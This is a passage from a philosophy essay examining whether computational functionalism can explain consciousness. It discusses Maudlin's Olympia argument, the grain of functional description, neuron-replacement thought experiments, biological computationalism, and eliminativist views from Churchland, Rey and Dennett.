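In *Conscious Computations*, Hardcastle objects that Maudlin's reasoning would also rule out any computational theory of multiplication, which she considers absurd. Suppose a machine can multiply any two numbers, but people only ever ask it to multiply by zero. Its answer is always zero, so a much simpler device could replace it without anyone noticing. The original machine counts as running a multiplication program only because of parts that never do anything.

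Hardcastle concludes that we should distinguish performing a particular computation from running a program. Multiplying seven by zero depends only on what happens at the time, while running a multiplication program also depends on what the machine would do with other numbers. Similarly, a particular experience depends on present activity, but being a conscious system requires the capacity for other experiences. So Olympia's arm has the toothache by itself, though it is not a conscious system. She accepts that if the wind blew leaves into a pattern matching her brain state on waking, the leaves would briefly have her experience.

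The comparison with multiplication damages Maudlin's argument less than it seems to. We have no reason to think that whether a machine is multiplying must depend only on its present activity, so we can accept that idle parts matter to multiplication. Maudlin's argument needs the claim that only present activity matters, and he makes that claim only about experience. Hardcastle's own solution also gives up nontriviality. She says that having a particular experience just is exhibiting the right pair of input and output, which would make an experience such as a toothache very easy to produce.

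Klein's *Dispositional implementation solves the superfluous structure problem* (2008) changes the definition of implementation instead. Klein summarises the difficulty this way: consciousness depends on activity, while computation depends on structure. On his account, whether a computation is going on depends entirely on changes in the intrinsic properties of the material that carries it out, so the idle structure is superfluous. A system can then implement a program for some inputs and not others. Jamming the copies of Klara reduces the number of tapes Olympia can handle but does not affect what it is doing with the current one.

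Klein's account ties computation to activity again, and it fits how we treat ordinary machines. A calculator whose "9" key is broken still adds when someone enters 2 + 3. But the calculator responds to the 2 and the 3, whereas Olympia's arm responds to nothing on the tape. If the arm's movement still counts as an episode of Klara's program, Klein has the same problem as Hardcastle. If it does not, the full Olympia is not running the program on this tape either, and Klein's view ends up close to Barnes's. The second option seems better, because it does not imply that an arm with a hose has a toothache.

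### Dispositions as physical facts

A physicalist can also accept Maudlin's description of Olympia and reject activity. A disposition is a tendency to do something in certain circumstances. A fragile glass, for example, tends to break if someone drops it. It is fragile even while it sits untouched in a cupboard, and its fragility is as physical as its weight. The blocked copies of Klara also have physical dispositions, because of the shape and position of their gears. If the toothache depends on those dispositions as well as on the arm, it still depends only on physical facts.

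In the essay that Nyman quotes, Jones says that a physicalist who gives this reply "abandons the claim that consciousness supervenes on activity". He adds that activity and dispositions may not be separable. The positions of all the particles at an instant do not determine what happens next. We also need their velocities or the laws of nature, so a physical description already includes something about how a system will develop.

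This shows that we cannot describe Olympia's arm without mentioning its dispositions, but Maudlin can agree. The arm has the same dispositions with and without the pieces of metal, as the pinball does with and without the distant pins. Philosophers disagree about whether something can lose a disposition without changing in itself (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, "Dispositions"). For example, a key seems to lose the power to open Anna's front door when she changes the lock. Because the pieces of metal change only the larger system's dispositions, the functionalist has to say that the toothache belongs to the whole of Olympia, including the idle parts, and not to the arm.

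Many ordinary facts depend on idle parts. Sprinklers protect a house even when there is no fire, and that protection ends when the pipe corrodes, even if nobody notices. Maudlin's opponent has to claim that having a toothache can depend on idle parts in the same way. That claim is consistent, but a toothache seems much more like something that is happening, and it would be strange if it stopped because of a change that affected nothing else at the time.

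The result is stranger still if we jam the copies of Klara one at a time. At first Olympia can respond correctly to almost any tape, and at the end only to the recorded one. Either her toothache stops when we jam some particular copy, or it fades gradually. If the program also makes her report her toothache, the arm produces the same report however many copies are jammed. A functionalist may reply that "toothache" is a vague word and that any of many slightly different programs is enough for a toothache. This deals with the loss of a few connections in Anna's brain, but it helps little with Olympia, because by the end only the arm still works.

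### Jones's division between cognition and consciousness

In the same essay, Jones suggests that "computationalism" covers two theories, one about cognition and one about consciousness. Thinking might depend on what a system would do with other inputs, and experience only on what is actually happening in it. Both would then depend on physical facts, but different ones.

The suggestion is plausible for thinking. If a student gave a brilliant answer to an exam question but had only memorised it, and could not have answered a slightly different question, we would not say that she understood the subject. Maudlin considers a similar division and doubts that it helps. He points out that Olympia would then solve a problem intelligently with the metal out of the way and stupidly with it in place, although she would do exactly the same things. But we already judge two students differently when one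 understands the subject and the other has memorised the answer, even if they write the same words, so this consequence isn't as odd as he suggests.

Jones's proposal does not save computational functionalism about pain, however, because it gives up the claim that running the right computation is sufficient for experience. It also separates Anna's pain from her beliefs about it. If beliefs are part of cognition, damaging enough idle connections in her brain could remove her belief that her knee hurts while leaving the pain as it was. She would still say "that hurts", because the activity that produces those words would not change.

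### The movie-graph argument

Bruno Marchal found his own version of the problem independently in 1988, according to *Olympia's Beautiful and Profound Mind*, a message summarising Maudlin's paper. In his version, a network of light-operated switches runs a program that is having a dream, and someone films the network. Later some of the switches fail, but projecting the film onto the network supplies the missing light at the right moments. If experience depends only on activity, the dream should continue. We can then let more switches fail until the film produces all the activity. But a film does not compute anything. Marchal (2009) says such records contain the right information but lack the logical relation between one step and the next.

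Maudlin and Marchal agree that computational functionalism conflicts with a physical account of experience. Maudlin therefore gives up the view that the right program is enough for consciousness, while Marchal keeps it and gives up the view that matter is basic. Marchal attaches consciousness to logical relations between states, which he takes to be immaterial, so he has to derive physics from arithmetic.

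In *Maudlin's Computation and Consciousness*, a discussion that Rudnyi (2017) began, Nyman asked Marchal how his argument differs from Maudlin's. Marchal answered that Maudlin concentrates on what the machine would have done with other inputs, while his own argument assumes we already know that a computation is a logical relation that needs nothing physical. He compared people who insist that only computations in matter can be conscious to creationists who accept the evidence for evolution but add that God was needed to make it possible.

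The comparison would be fair if arithmetic explained the physical world as well as evolution explains species, but Marchal has not shown that it does. His assumption about computation also begs the question against anyone who thinks computing is a physical process. They can reply that the film differs physically from the working switches, because only the switches would have responded to different light. Jones similarly says that a computationalist need not attribute a mind to a recording, any more than to the characters in a movie.

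### Which physicalists have a problem

Olympia with the pieces of metal differs physically from Olympia without them, so a physicalist can say that one has a toothache and the other does not without admitting anything non-physical. Maudlin's argument shows only that computational functionalism, on the usual definition of implementation, and the claim that experience depends on present activity alone cannot both be true.

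Type physicalists who identify pain with the firing of C-fibres can accept the whole argument, because they never believed that running a program was enough for pain. Reductive physicalists who identify pain with a computation must either accept that pain can depend on idle parts or adopt a definition of computation that takes account of which parts are doing something.

If pain can depend on idle parts, it may also lack physical effects. Suppose the program makes Olympia wince. She winces whether the copies work or are jammed, but she has a toothache only when they work. The toothache therefore apparently makes no difference to the wince, so it would not count as a cause even on the view that causes are difference-makers. This may not be true of Anna, since anything that removed the pain from an ordinary brain would probably change which neurons fired. But the main argument for physicalism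 relies on the premise that pains have physical effects, so a physicalist should be reluctant to accept a theory on which a toothache could have none.

The other choice requires functionalists to give up less. Maudlin has no objection to a brain in which silicon chips replace the neurons, or even one in which tanks send pulses of water through pipes, provided that the parts act on one another in the same pattern. Olympia lacks that pattern because its slack chains carry no pulses. A functionalist who requires the pattern can still hold that pain can be realized in many different ways, but has to describe the brain in enough detail to show which parts act on which.

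## Which level of functional description could matter

A functional description of a system covers which of its parts act on which, and the description's *grain* is how much physical detail it keeps. At a coarse grain, Anna's brain turns scraped knees into winces. At a finer grain it is a network of neurons that make one another fire, and at a still finer grain it is a vast number of interacting particles. All these descriptions could be objectively true at once, so a computational functionalist has to say which of them must also be true of another system for it to feel the same pain.

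### The coarsest and the finest descriptions

The coarsest description lists only inputs and outputs, and a lookup table can satisfy it. Jones, in the essay that Nyman quotes, explains how a table could hold a conversation. Its builders would match each reply to everything said so far, because people would soon notice a machine that always answered the same question the same way. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there would be up to 10⁴⁰⁰ conversations of 100 words, so nobody could build the table. But if it existed, it could say everything Anna says about her knee, and hardly anyone thinks it would feel pain.

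At the other extreme, the finest level of description, Jones thinks functionalism becomes "practically tautologous". Physics arguably describes only how things are arranged and how they behave. An electron's charge, for example, is its tendency to attract some particles and repel others. If so, the finest functional description of a brain is its physical description, and the claim that consciousness depends on function at this level means only that it depends on the physical facts, which every physicalist already believes. Jones notes that this assumes physics does not describe any intrinsic properties behind the behaviour. But rejecting the assumption doesn't help a functionalist, because there would then be physical facts that no functional description captured.

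Computational functionalism therefore makes a distinctive claim only at some grain between the two. Even there, a description of a computation leaves out details such as whether its steps happen at the same time. A serial computer, which carries out one step at a time, can solve any problem a parallel computer can, though it may take longer. Jones points out that if experience required many things to happen at once, two machines that computed the same answers could differ in experience. Functionalists can include timing in their descriptions, but they need a reason to think it matters to pain. They cannot simply choose the grain that makes a difference to pain, because they would first have to know which changes to Anna's brain would change how her knee feels.

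### Real patterns

Functionalists could avoid choosing a grain arbitrarily if only some descriptions captured real patterns. Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, proposes a test for whether a pattern is real. He wanted a milder realism about beliefs, which philosophers often assumed must either be fully real or not exist at all. He points out that we predict what people will do by ascribing beliefs and desires to them, which could not work unless the world had some order for us to exploit.

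Dennett illustrates the test with a picture of 900 dots, in ten rows of ninety. In each row, ten black dots alternate with ten white ones, so the picture shows five black bars. Reporting the colour of every dot takes 900 bits, but describing the bars takes far fewer. If the printer gets some dots wrong, we can add a list of exceptions. Dennett counts the bars as a real pattern until there are so many errors that the description and the list together reach 900 bits.

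A pattern can pass Dennett's test whether or not anyone has found the shorter description, so it does not depend on an actual observer, whereas Searle thinks syntax does. But Dennett keeps what he calls a "loose but unbreakable link to observers", because a pattern has to be something an observer could in principle recognise.

The Game of Life, which Dennett also discusses, shows how such patterns can exist at more than one level. It takes place on a grid of cells that are each ON or OFF. At every step, each cell follows the same rule, as *The Existence of Software* explains:

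- an ON cell stays ON if two or three of its eight neighbours are ON, and otherwise turns OFF;
- an OFF cell turns ON if exactly three of its neighbours are ON, and otherwise stays OFF.

One arrangement of five ON cells, the glider, develops like this:

```
start      step 1     step 2     step 3     step 4
. # . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .
. . # .    # . # .    . . # .    . # . .    . . # .
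# # # .    . # # .    # . # .    . . # #    . . . #
. . . .    . # . .    . # # .    . # # .    . # # #
```

After four steps the original shape is back, one cell lower and one cell further to the right. We can say that the glider has moved, even though the cells themselves only turn ON and OFF. Describing the pattern this way saves a lot of work. On a grid of 100 by 100 cells, listing the state of every cell for 200 steps takes two million bits. If we know there is a glider near the top left corner, we can say at once that after 200 steps it will be 50 cells lower and 50 further to the right.

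The positions of the five starting cells and the rule for cells also form a short description, and they determine everything that happens, so length alone doesn't favour the glider description. The glider description does let us predict where the glider will be without applying the rule two million times. But that prediction fails if the glider runs into something, whereas the rule always holds.

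Runestone Academy's *Realism* defends the reality of gliders by comparing them to hurricanes, which are patterns of air flow, and to people, whose cells also change over time. This is a fair reply to anyone who accepts that hurricanes are real but objects that a glider is no more real than a constellation, which is only a group of stars that people happen to see as a shape. If a glider is real, so is the laptop's sorting, since knowing that the laptop is running a bubble sort lets us predict when it will stop without calculating any voltages.

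### Whether predictive usefulness is enough

A pattern can be real without being a pain. According to McAllister, Dennett's criteria for a real pattern are economy of description and projectability, which means roughly that the pattern continues to hold in new cases. Many patterns in the blood flow, chemistry and neural firing of Anna's brain probably meet these criteria, but the criteria don't identify which of them is her pain. The problem remains even if we consider only computations. *Does neural computation feel like something?* points out that some levels of the brain's processing are conscious while others are not, and that nobody knows why.

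How much detail a pattern includes may also depend on our purposes. Dennett says that two pictures with different dots out of place count as the same pattern if we only care that they show bars with a quarter of the dots affected by noise. This causes no trouble for pictures, but if someone replaced Anna's brain with a rough copy, whether the copy felt pain would not seem to depend on which differences we cared about. Papineau could accept that the answer depends on how we decide to use the word "pain", but most functionalists want a more objective answer.

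Dennett's test of predictive usefulness also favours patterns in behaviour. If we applied it only to what a system says and does, ascribing pain to the giant lookup table would be as useful as ascribing it to Anna. We can avoid this result by also applying the test to the system's inner workings, but then we have to decide how far inside to look. Dennett might answer that pain involves nothing beyond the patterns that help us understand and predict people. That would be a substantive claim about pain, and the fact that gliders are real does not support it.

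Millhouse (2021) thinks it is unclear how much realism Dennett's test supports, and proposes a stricter one. A physical system instantiates a pattern well if a short program can translate the system's states into the pattern. For the laptop, a short rule about which voltages count as 1 and which as 0 is enough. To find a bubble sort in Putnam's rock, we would need a list matching the rock's states to the stages of the sort one by one. The test therefore gives functionalists a reason to ignore the rock. But it does not always select a single computation, because the two rules for grouping the voltages in Shagrir's three-level gate are equally short. It also does not determine which computations are conscious.

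### Replacing neurons one at a time

Chalmers argued in 1995 that a description at about the level of neurons is detailed enough. Suppose a surgeon replaces Anna's neurons one by one with silicon chips. Seth, in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, explains that each chip must respond to every possible input exactly as the neuron it replaces did. If it does, the rest of the brain carries on as before. Even after every neuron has been replaced, Anna still winces and says it hurts when she scrapes her knee.

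If the silicon brain feels nothing, her pain must have either vanished when a single neuron was replaced, which is hard to believe, or faded gradually. If it faded, at some point Anna felt only a faint tickle while sincerely insisting that her knee hurt badly. She would have been completely wrong about her own experience, even though she was attentive and could reason as well as ever. Chalmers finds this implausible and concludes that her pain never changed.

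In his second argument, a switch passes control back and forth between part of Anna's brain and a silicon duplicate. If the two produced different experiences, her pain could come and go each time someone flipped the switch. She would never notice, because the switch does not affect what she thinks or says.

Both arguments assume that a chip only has to copy what a neuron does to its neighbours, whatever goes on inside it. Jones objects that the surgeon could go on to replace groups of chips with larger devices, and those with still larger ones, until a single lookup table controlled Anna's body. She would talk the same way throughout. Since hardly anyone thinks the table would feel anything, her experience would presumably fade at some stage, so preserving function does not always preserve experience.

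Chalmers can reply that he requires the surgeon to preserve Anna's internal organisation as well as her behaviour. As the devices get larger, less of her reasoning takes place, and eventually there may be nobody left to be mistaken about her pain. This is a good reply, but it does not establish how large the devices can be before her reasoning stops, or whether her pain would last as long as her reasoning did.

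Jones also doubts that fading is so implausible. If someone moved Anna to an exact replica of her bedroom while she slept, she would wake up with a false belief about where she was, although nothing in her head had changed. Similarly, after the surgery she would still believe, falsely, that she had neurons in her head. But people seem to know that their knees hurt by noticing how they feel, which is not how they learn where they are or what their heads contain. Jones's examples make it easier to accept that Anna could be wrong about her pain, but he does not claim they show that silicon would destroy it.

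A sceptic may not trust Anna's reports anyway. Euan McLean describes Schwitzgebel's version of this objection in *Computational functionalism probably can’t explain phenomenal consciousness*, part of his 2024 essay series on the forum LessWrong. Chalmers needs to convince people who doubt that a silicon brain is conscious, so they have no reason to believe a half-silicon Anna when she says that nothing has changed. Block similarly says that Chalmers's argument begs the question, because if experience depends on neurons, replacing them would change it, and Anna might not notice.

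Other critics doubt that the chips could exist. Seth cites the philosopher Rosa Cao's example of nitric oxide, which carries signals between neurons and passes freely through their membranes. A chip would need to detect it at an enormous number of places. McLean adds that the chip would have to absorb other signalling chemicals, turn them into new ones and release those, so its designers might end up building a neuron. A functionalist can answer that the chips need only copy the effects that matter to what Anna thinks and feels, but the thought experiment was supposed to help us identify those effects.

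### Functional states that are not computational

The right level of functional description may lie between behaviour and physics without being computational. Piccinini (2018), in *Non-Computational Functionalism*, argues that computing mechanisms are a small subset of functional mechanisms. Computing mechanisms can work in any suitable medium, whereas a heart has to move a liquid.

Piccinini thinks much of cognition is computational. It seems to depend most on the frequency and timing of neurons' signals, which other materials could reproduce. But consciousness might be a large-scale physical state of the brain whose function depends on particular physical properties. In that case, other systems could be conscious if they had the right causal powers, but computation alone would not be enough.

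This differs from type physicalism, because Piccinini holds that a higher-level functional property consists of only some of the causal powers of whatever realizes it. For example, heart muscle can pump blood and burn sugar, but only pumping is needed for being a heart. Consciousness could likewise be realized in different ways, although Piccinini allows that only one kind of structure may turn out to support it.

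He does not say which physical properties matter, because nobody knows. He also leaves open whether consciousness helps organisms, for example by letting them combine information from different senses, or is a by-product of something else that helps them. He has described a serious possibility, though not a worked-out theory, so defending functional descriptions against Searle and Lerchner is not enough to defend computation.

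### McLean on whether the brain has a program

A laptop has a level at which we can describe its program and ignore most of its physics. In *Is the mind a program?* (2024), McLean argues that brains probably have no such level. He is attacking what he calls practical computational functionalism, the claim that a computer small enough to fit on Earth could simulate someone's brain at normal speed and have exactly the same experience. For this to be true, he says, there must be a description of the brain that meets three conditions:

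- It is simple enough for such a computer to run.
- It is causally closed, so that we can predict the brain's later states at this level without any lower-level details.
- It contains everything that determines the person's experience.

Causal closure here concerns one level of description, unlike the causal closure of physics. A description that mentions only which neurons are firing is simple enough to run, but McLean thinks it is not causally closed. His main example, also from Cao, is ATP, the molecule that supplies cells with energy. ATP also carries signals between cells. Outside cells it breaks down into adenosine, which makes neurons less likely to fire and seems to make animals sleepy. Inside neurons it helps produce another molecule that can take less than a second to change how they respond. If we add ATP to the description, we may also have to add whatever affects how ATP spreads,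 such as temperature and electric fields, and the description soon becomes too complicated to run.

McLean also argues that there was no evolutionary pressure to separate a program from its hardware. Engineers separate them so that one program can run on many machines, but a brain never has to run another brain's program. The separation also takes more energy. He says computers with more brain-like hardware can be 10,000 times more energy-efficient than ordinary processors. And natural selection adapts whatever is already there, making small changes throughout a system instead of adding a separate part for each new feature.

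One critic on the forum replied that algorithms may have inputs. What Anna sees affects her thoughts, but her brain could still be running an algorithm. The same is true of noise. A program that uses random numbers to estimate an answer whose exact value is 8.00 might give 7.98 on one run and 8.01 on another. If the random numbers came from a wind gauge, we would have to simulate the weather to reproduce a particular run, but not to run the same algorithm. The critic also imagined a chance connection in someone's brain that, once every few years, makes them think of the Red Army when they think of bananas. Leaving this out of a simulation would change a few of their thoughts but hardly omit anything important about their mind.

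McLean answered that he was worried about systematic influences, not random noise. Small physical details, he said, might affect the brain in ways that the algorithm needs in order to work. He agreed that causal closure comes in degrees and that a program like the one in the example is closed enough. Other readers replied that he had listed mechanisms that might matter without showing that any of them plays a major part, and that fluctuations in ATP, for example, might just be a source of error. McLean said that there were so many such mechanisms that at least one probably mattered.

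The critics are right that a brain can run an algorithm without being perfectly closed at any level above physics, since no laptop is perfectly closed either. McLean's argument is stronger against the claim that a simulation would have the same experience as the brain, which is how he presents it. He says that whether the simulation would have any experience is a different question. So even if he is right about the banana connection, a simulation of Anna could still feel pain when it represented a scraped knee.

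### Biological computation

Neuroscientists have recently made similar arguments. In *A new theory of biological computation might explain consciousness*, Milinkovic (2026) summarises biological computationalism, a view he developed with Jaan Aru. They hold that brains compute, but not as digital computers do, and Milinkovic concludes that in a brain "the algorithm is the substrate". A neuron either fires or does not, but its firing depends on voltages and chemical concentrations that change continuously. Processes at different scales, from single molecules to the whole brain, affect one another so closely that changing the implementation changes the computation. The brain's limited energy supply also shapes how it works at every scale.

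Milinkovic thinks a nonliving machine might be conscious if engineers built it so that its computing depended on its physical dynamics in the same way. But then we could no longer copy the computation onto just any suitable computer, which was a large part of the appeal of computational functionalism. And if the description included everything in the substrate, it would be at the finest grain, where Jones says functionalism is trivial. Milinkovic therefore needs to say which physical details belong to the computation.

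Seth goes further and defends biological naturalism, which he defines as the view that only living systems are conscious, though perhaps not all of them. He cites work suggesting that neurons sometimes fire to protect themselves from a build-up of harmful forms of oxygen. If so, we cannot fully separate a neuron's signalling from the processes that keep it alive. Like Bishop and Nasuto, he emphasises that living things produce and repair their own parts. He connects this with experience through the theory that the brain perceives by predicting its sensory signals. Some of those predictions concern the body and help keep it alive, and Seth thinks emotions and the basic feeling of being alive may arise from them.

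The protective signals are good evidence that metabolism affects firing, but weaker evidence that a conscious system must have a metabolism, because a chip could send the same signals at the same times for a different reason. Seth presents such findings as reasons to doubt that silicon could do what neurons do, but not as proof that it couldn't.

He also describes an experiment in which Adrian Thompson used a process modelled on evolution to configure electronic chips for various tasks. Some of the chips relied on how far their components were from the power supply, and others worked only at certain room temperatures, so function can depend on physical detail even in things that aren't alive. As McLean would expect, evolution-like processes can produce devices with no clean separation between program and hardware. But ordinary programs can perform the same tasks, so other devices could do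 the same job with that separation intact.

*Artificial Intelligence as an Opportunity for the Science of Consciousness* (2025) objects that Milinkovic and Aru have not shown that biological computation is part of what consciousness is. They point out that experience, like the brain's processes, is unified and sensitive to context, but biological computation may only be how brains happen to produce consciousness.

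Klatzmann and Doerig (2026), in *What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI*, ask how to test these views. Suppose biological naturalists say that a machine could process information exactly as a brain does and still not be conscious. Then a patient with a chip in place of part of their brain would behave and report just as before, so no experiment could show that their experience had changed. If biological naturalists instead say that living tissue can process information in ways that machines cannot, they can look for those ways and test whether consciousness depends on them. Klatzmann and Doerig point out that this claim is compatible with computational functionalism, because only living things may be able to perform the right computations.

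They find little evidence for it so far. Some experiments link consciousness to the way neurons combine signals in their branches, but nobody has shown that a machine could not do the same. Some also argue that machines would struggle to copy certain features of brains, but nobody has shown that consciousness depends on those features. For example, digital computers cannot exactly reproduce a system that varies continuously and magnifies tiny differences, but the same is true of the weather, and they can still model how a hurricane forms and how fast it moves.

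Their objection about testing also applies to computational functionalists, because the patient's unchanged report cannot confirm that the experience stayed the same either. Klatzmann and Doerig can answer that scientists have to rely on reports to study consciousness. But relying on reports limits what we can learn about grain from experiments. If a change in ATP alters what Anna says about her knee, it must have altered how some of her neurons fire, so a functionalist can add that effect to the description. If the change doesn't affect how her neurons fire, she will say the same things even if her knee has stopped hurting.

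## What remains for computation if consciousness is denied

Most of the arguments about grain assume that Anna's knee either hurts or does not, whatever she says about it. Eliminative physicalists reject assumptions of this kind, but they disagree about which mental states to eliminate. Paul Churchland wants to eliminate beliefs and desires, while Georges Rey and the illusionists want to eliminate phenomenal consciousness. The two views are independent, and neither settles whether Anna's brain computes. Someone could deny that she believes anything about her knee and still accept that it hurts, or deny that her pain has a phenomenal feel and still explain her limp by her belief that the knee is injured.

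### Folk psychology as a failed theory

Churchland (1981), in *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes*, argues that our everyday understanding of one another is a theory, which philosophers call folk psychology. Like other theories, it has laws. For example, anyone who fears that something is true wants it not to be true, and anyone who believes that *p*, and that if *p* then *q*, will also believe that *q*, unless they are confused or distracted. Churchland compares these with the law that a body of mass *m* under a net force *f* accelerates at *f*/*m*. Folk psychology relies on relations between propositions, the things people believe or fear, just as the law about acceleration relies on relations between numbers.

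Churchland treats folk psychology, our everyday way of explaining behavior by beliefs and desires, as a theory that is probably false. He argues that it explains almost nothing about sleep, mental illness, memory or how someone catches a ball on the run, that it has hardly improved since Sophocles, and that its categories don't fit those of neuroscience. It also has trouble explaining learning, because infants have to learn how to form and use beliefs, and they cannot do that by using beliefs. Critics answer that an incomplete theory need not be false. Churchland claims only that we should take elimination seriously.

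He says little about pain because he thought materialists had already largely dealt with sensations. So even if he is right about beliefs, Anna's knee could still hurt.

### The alchemist's defence

Functionalists can reply that beliefs are functional states, which physically different systems can share, so no theory about neurons could replace beliefs. Zenon Pylyshyn, for example, argued that looking for beliefs in the brain's wiring is like looking for a program's symbols in a computer's circuits.

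Churchland answers with a parody. Alchemists explained the properties of substances by four spirits, mercury, sulphur, yellow arsenic and sal ammoniac. Mercury, for instance, was supposed to make metals shiny and able to melt. Chemists later explained the same properties by atoms and dropped the spirits. But an alchemist could have replied that "being ensouled by mercury" is a functional state, defined by dispositions to reflect light, to melt when heated and to combine with other matter in the same state. Many substances could realize this state, so he could say that atomic chemistry described a different level. He could even claim to know several ways of making gold, if anything that behaved roughly like gold counted as gold.

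This defence might have sounded reasonable at the time, but it would have protected a terrible theory. Churchland points out that one could defend phlogiston the same way. The parody succeeds against anyone who thinks that calling beliefs functional is enough to save them, but it doesn't show that functional descriptions are bad in general. If we know that a system is running a bubble sort, we can work out when it will stop, whatever it is made of, whereas the alchemists had little success in using their spirits to predict anything new. Functionalists about belief therefore have to show that the roles they describe support new predictions, as the description of a bubble sort does.

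Churchland agrees that some functional description of the mind might be correct. He says eliminative materialism is "strictly consistent" with the claim that the essence of a cognitive system lies in its abstract functional organisation. He insists only that the correct account will resemble folk psychology about as much as modern chemistry resembles alchemy.

### Computing without beliefs

In 1981 Churchland could only guess what would replace beliefs. He imagined a theory that describes the brain's state as a four- or five-dimensional solid, with laws for how such solids move and interact. A sentence that someone accepts would be like a one-dimensional shadow of the solid, carrying some information about it but leaving most of it out.

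By the time of *A Neurocomputational Perspective* (1989), he had a more definite theory, based on artificial neural networks. The activity of *n* neurons at a given moment is a list of *n* numbers, or vector, which we can picture as a point in a space of *n* dimensions. The connections between neurons turn one vector into another. In a simple model, the activity *y* of a receiving neuron is

*y* = *f*(*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ),

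where each *x* is the activity of a sending neuron, each *w* is the strength of its connection, and *f* turns the total into a level of activity. If two senders have activities of 0.8 and 0.5, and their connections have strengths of 1 and −1, the total is 0.3. The network learns by changing the strengths. Patricia Churchland and the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski applied similar ideas to real nervous systems in *The Computational Brain* (1992).

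On this theory the brain computes without manipulating sentences. So the best-known eliminativists kept computation and used it to explain what they had previously explained by beliefs. Stephen Stich had reached a related position from more conventional computational psychology. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, he wanted psychologists to classify inner states by their syntax or physical properties rather than by what they are about. In 1990, William Ramsey, Stich and Joseph Garon argued that some neural networks spread each piece of information over so many connections that nothing in the network corresponds to a single belief. Critics replied that a careful enough analysis can pick out the parts that correspond to individual beliefs, or that having a belief does not require a separate part.

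Other philosophers who reject inner representations also reject computation. Anthony Chemero treats an animal and its surroundings as one system, and explains the animal's behaviour with the mathematics of systems that change continuously over time. Whether the brain computes therefore depends on which theory best explains it, and denying that beliefs exist doesn't settle the question. A theory of vectors also doesn't establish whether transforming them in the right way would be enough for pain.

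### Rey's machine

Georges Rey uses computational psychology to argue against consciousness. His argument, which dates from the 1980s, starts from a machine that thinks. Pećnjak (2005), in *How to Eliminate Computational Eliminativism*, lists the eight things that Rey says it would need:

1. a formal language, with rules for reasoning about what is possible and about "here" and "now";
2. methods for forming hypotheses and choosing between them;
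3. rules for making decisions, with some basic preferences;
4. sensors;
5. devices for acting;
6. a system for keeping track of its own states;
7. enough English to describe those states;
8. what Rey calls the Cartesian intuition, a disposition to insist that it is conscious, whatever anyone's theories or instruments may suggest.

The sensors produce sentences about what the machine observes. The machine compares these sentences with the consequences of its hypotheses, keeps the hypotheses that fit best, and uses them with its preferences to choose an action. If we gave it a leg with damage sensors, it could notice a scrape, conclude that its knee was injured, decide to rest the leg and say "that hurts". If we doubted it, it would say that it could not be wrong about its own pain.

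Most of us would still hesitate to call this machine conscious. But Rey thinks the same kinds of process that explain the machine's behavior also explain everything people think, perceive and say about themselves. If we don't need consciousness to explain the machine, we don't need it to explain people either, and we should not believe in things that explain nothing. Rey suggests the "inner light" we associate with consciousness may only be a leftover from Descartes's picture of the mind.

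Nyman had said that physicalists could keep the computational account of the mind only by eliminating the mind. Rey accepts something like this for consciousness, but he keeps thoughts and perceptions as real computational processes. His machine acts on the beliefs and preferences that Churchland wanted to eliminate. In a later paper, Rey distinguishes a weak kind of consciousness, which a desktop computer might have, from the strong kind that most people believe they have. He says it seems virtually impossible to imagine what further physical condition such a computer would have to meet to be conscious in the strong sense.

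### Keeping consciousness or extending it to the machine

One way to resist Rey is to deny that people and the machine are alike in every relevant way. Pećnjak points out that gravity and the force between electric charges are different forces, even though their formulas have the same form (the product of two quantities, divided by the square of the distance, times a constant). A person and a machine could similarly share a computational description and still differ in ways that matter to consciousness. Rey's eight conditions are very general, and computers that run the same program can work differently in detail.

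This is the problem of grain again, and it does leave room for consciousness. But physicists can tell gravity and the electric force apart by their effects, since two positive charges repel each other and two masses do not. If Anna and the machine behave and describe themselves in the same way, we have no comparable evidence that they differ.

Pećnjak's better reply is that consciousness is something we want to explain, not something posited to explain something else. His example is the difference between dreamless sleep and a walk through an art gallery, which seems obvious to anyone who has experienced both. We may drop a hypothesis because it explains nothing, but we can't simplify a theory by ignoring what we observed. Rey can answer that we have observed only that people judge themselves to be conscious, which the eighth condition already accounts for. They therefore disagree about whether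 the evidence includes how the gallery looks to Pećnjak, as he thinks, or only his belief that it looks some way to him.

Pećnjak also suggests that when he and the machine both say "I am conscious", he may be referring to a feeling and the machine only to a string of symbols. He admits that he could not confirm this by examining the machine, or another person, from outside. The suggestion assumes that he has feelings of the kind Rey denies.

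Finally, he reverses Rey's argument. If people are conscious and the eight conditions explain the human mind, then a machine that meets them must be conscious too. Both versions assume that the machine has everything relevant that we have, but Rey starts from our doubts about the machine. Our confidence that we are conscious seems much firmer than those doubts, since we have never met such a machine and the doubts may come from its unfamiliarity. But the reversed argument helps computational functionalists only if the eight conditions leave out nothing that matters, and biological naturalists would say that they leave out life.

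### Dennett on qualia

In *Quining Qualia*, Dennett (1988) discusses "qualia", the philosophers' word for the ways things seem to us, such as the look of a glass of milk at sunset. He accepts that conscious experience is real and has properties, but he denies that any of these properties are impossible to put into words, intrinsic, private or directly known, as philosophers have claimed.

Dennett illustrates the intuition he opposes with a machine that analyses wine and prints a description in the style of a wine critic. It might outperform human tasters in every test, but most people would say it lacks the taste itself. Dennett thinks it is a mistake to suppose that a taste would remain if we took away everything it makes us notice, remember and do.

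One of his arguments involves a surgeon who operates on someone's colour vision. Suppose Anna wakes up after the operation and finds that the grass looks red and the sky looks yellow. The surgeon could have caused this in two ways:

- by switching signals early in her visual system, which would presumably change her colour qualia;
- by leaving those signals alone and changing the memory links she uses to compare today's colours with yesterday's, which would presumably leave her qualia as they were and change only her reactions to them.

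Anna would notice the same thing after either operation, so she could not tell whether her qualia had changed unless she asked someone who knew what the surgeon had done. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that she knows her qualia directly. A defender of qualia could consistently say that she directly knows only her present qualia and has to rely on memory for past ones. But then she doesn't directly know whether the grass looks the same as it did yesterday, which is the sort of thing we expected her to know directly.

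In an earlier argument described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dennett discusses patients on morphine who say that they are in terrible pain but do not find it unpleasant. Either they are wrong about being in pain, or pain need not be unpleasant. Dennett thinks that our concept of pain rules out both, so it may not apply to anything. If so, programmers' failure to produce pain in a computer doesn't show a limit on what computation can do, because brains don't produce anything that fits the concept either. One could instead conclude that we were wrong to think pain is always unpleasant. Pain asymbolia suggests this, and we can accept it without denying that Anna's knee hurts.

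### Whether an illusion has to be felt

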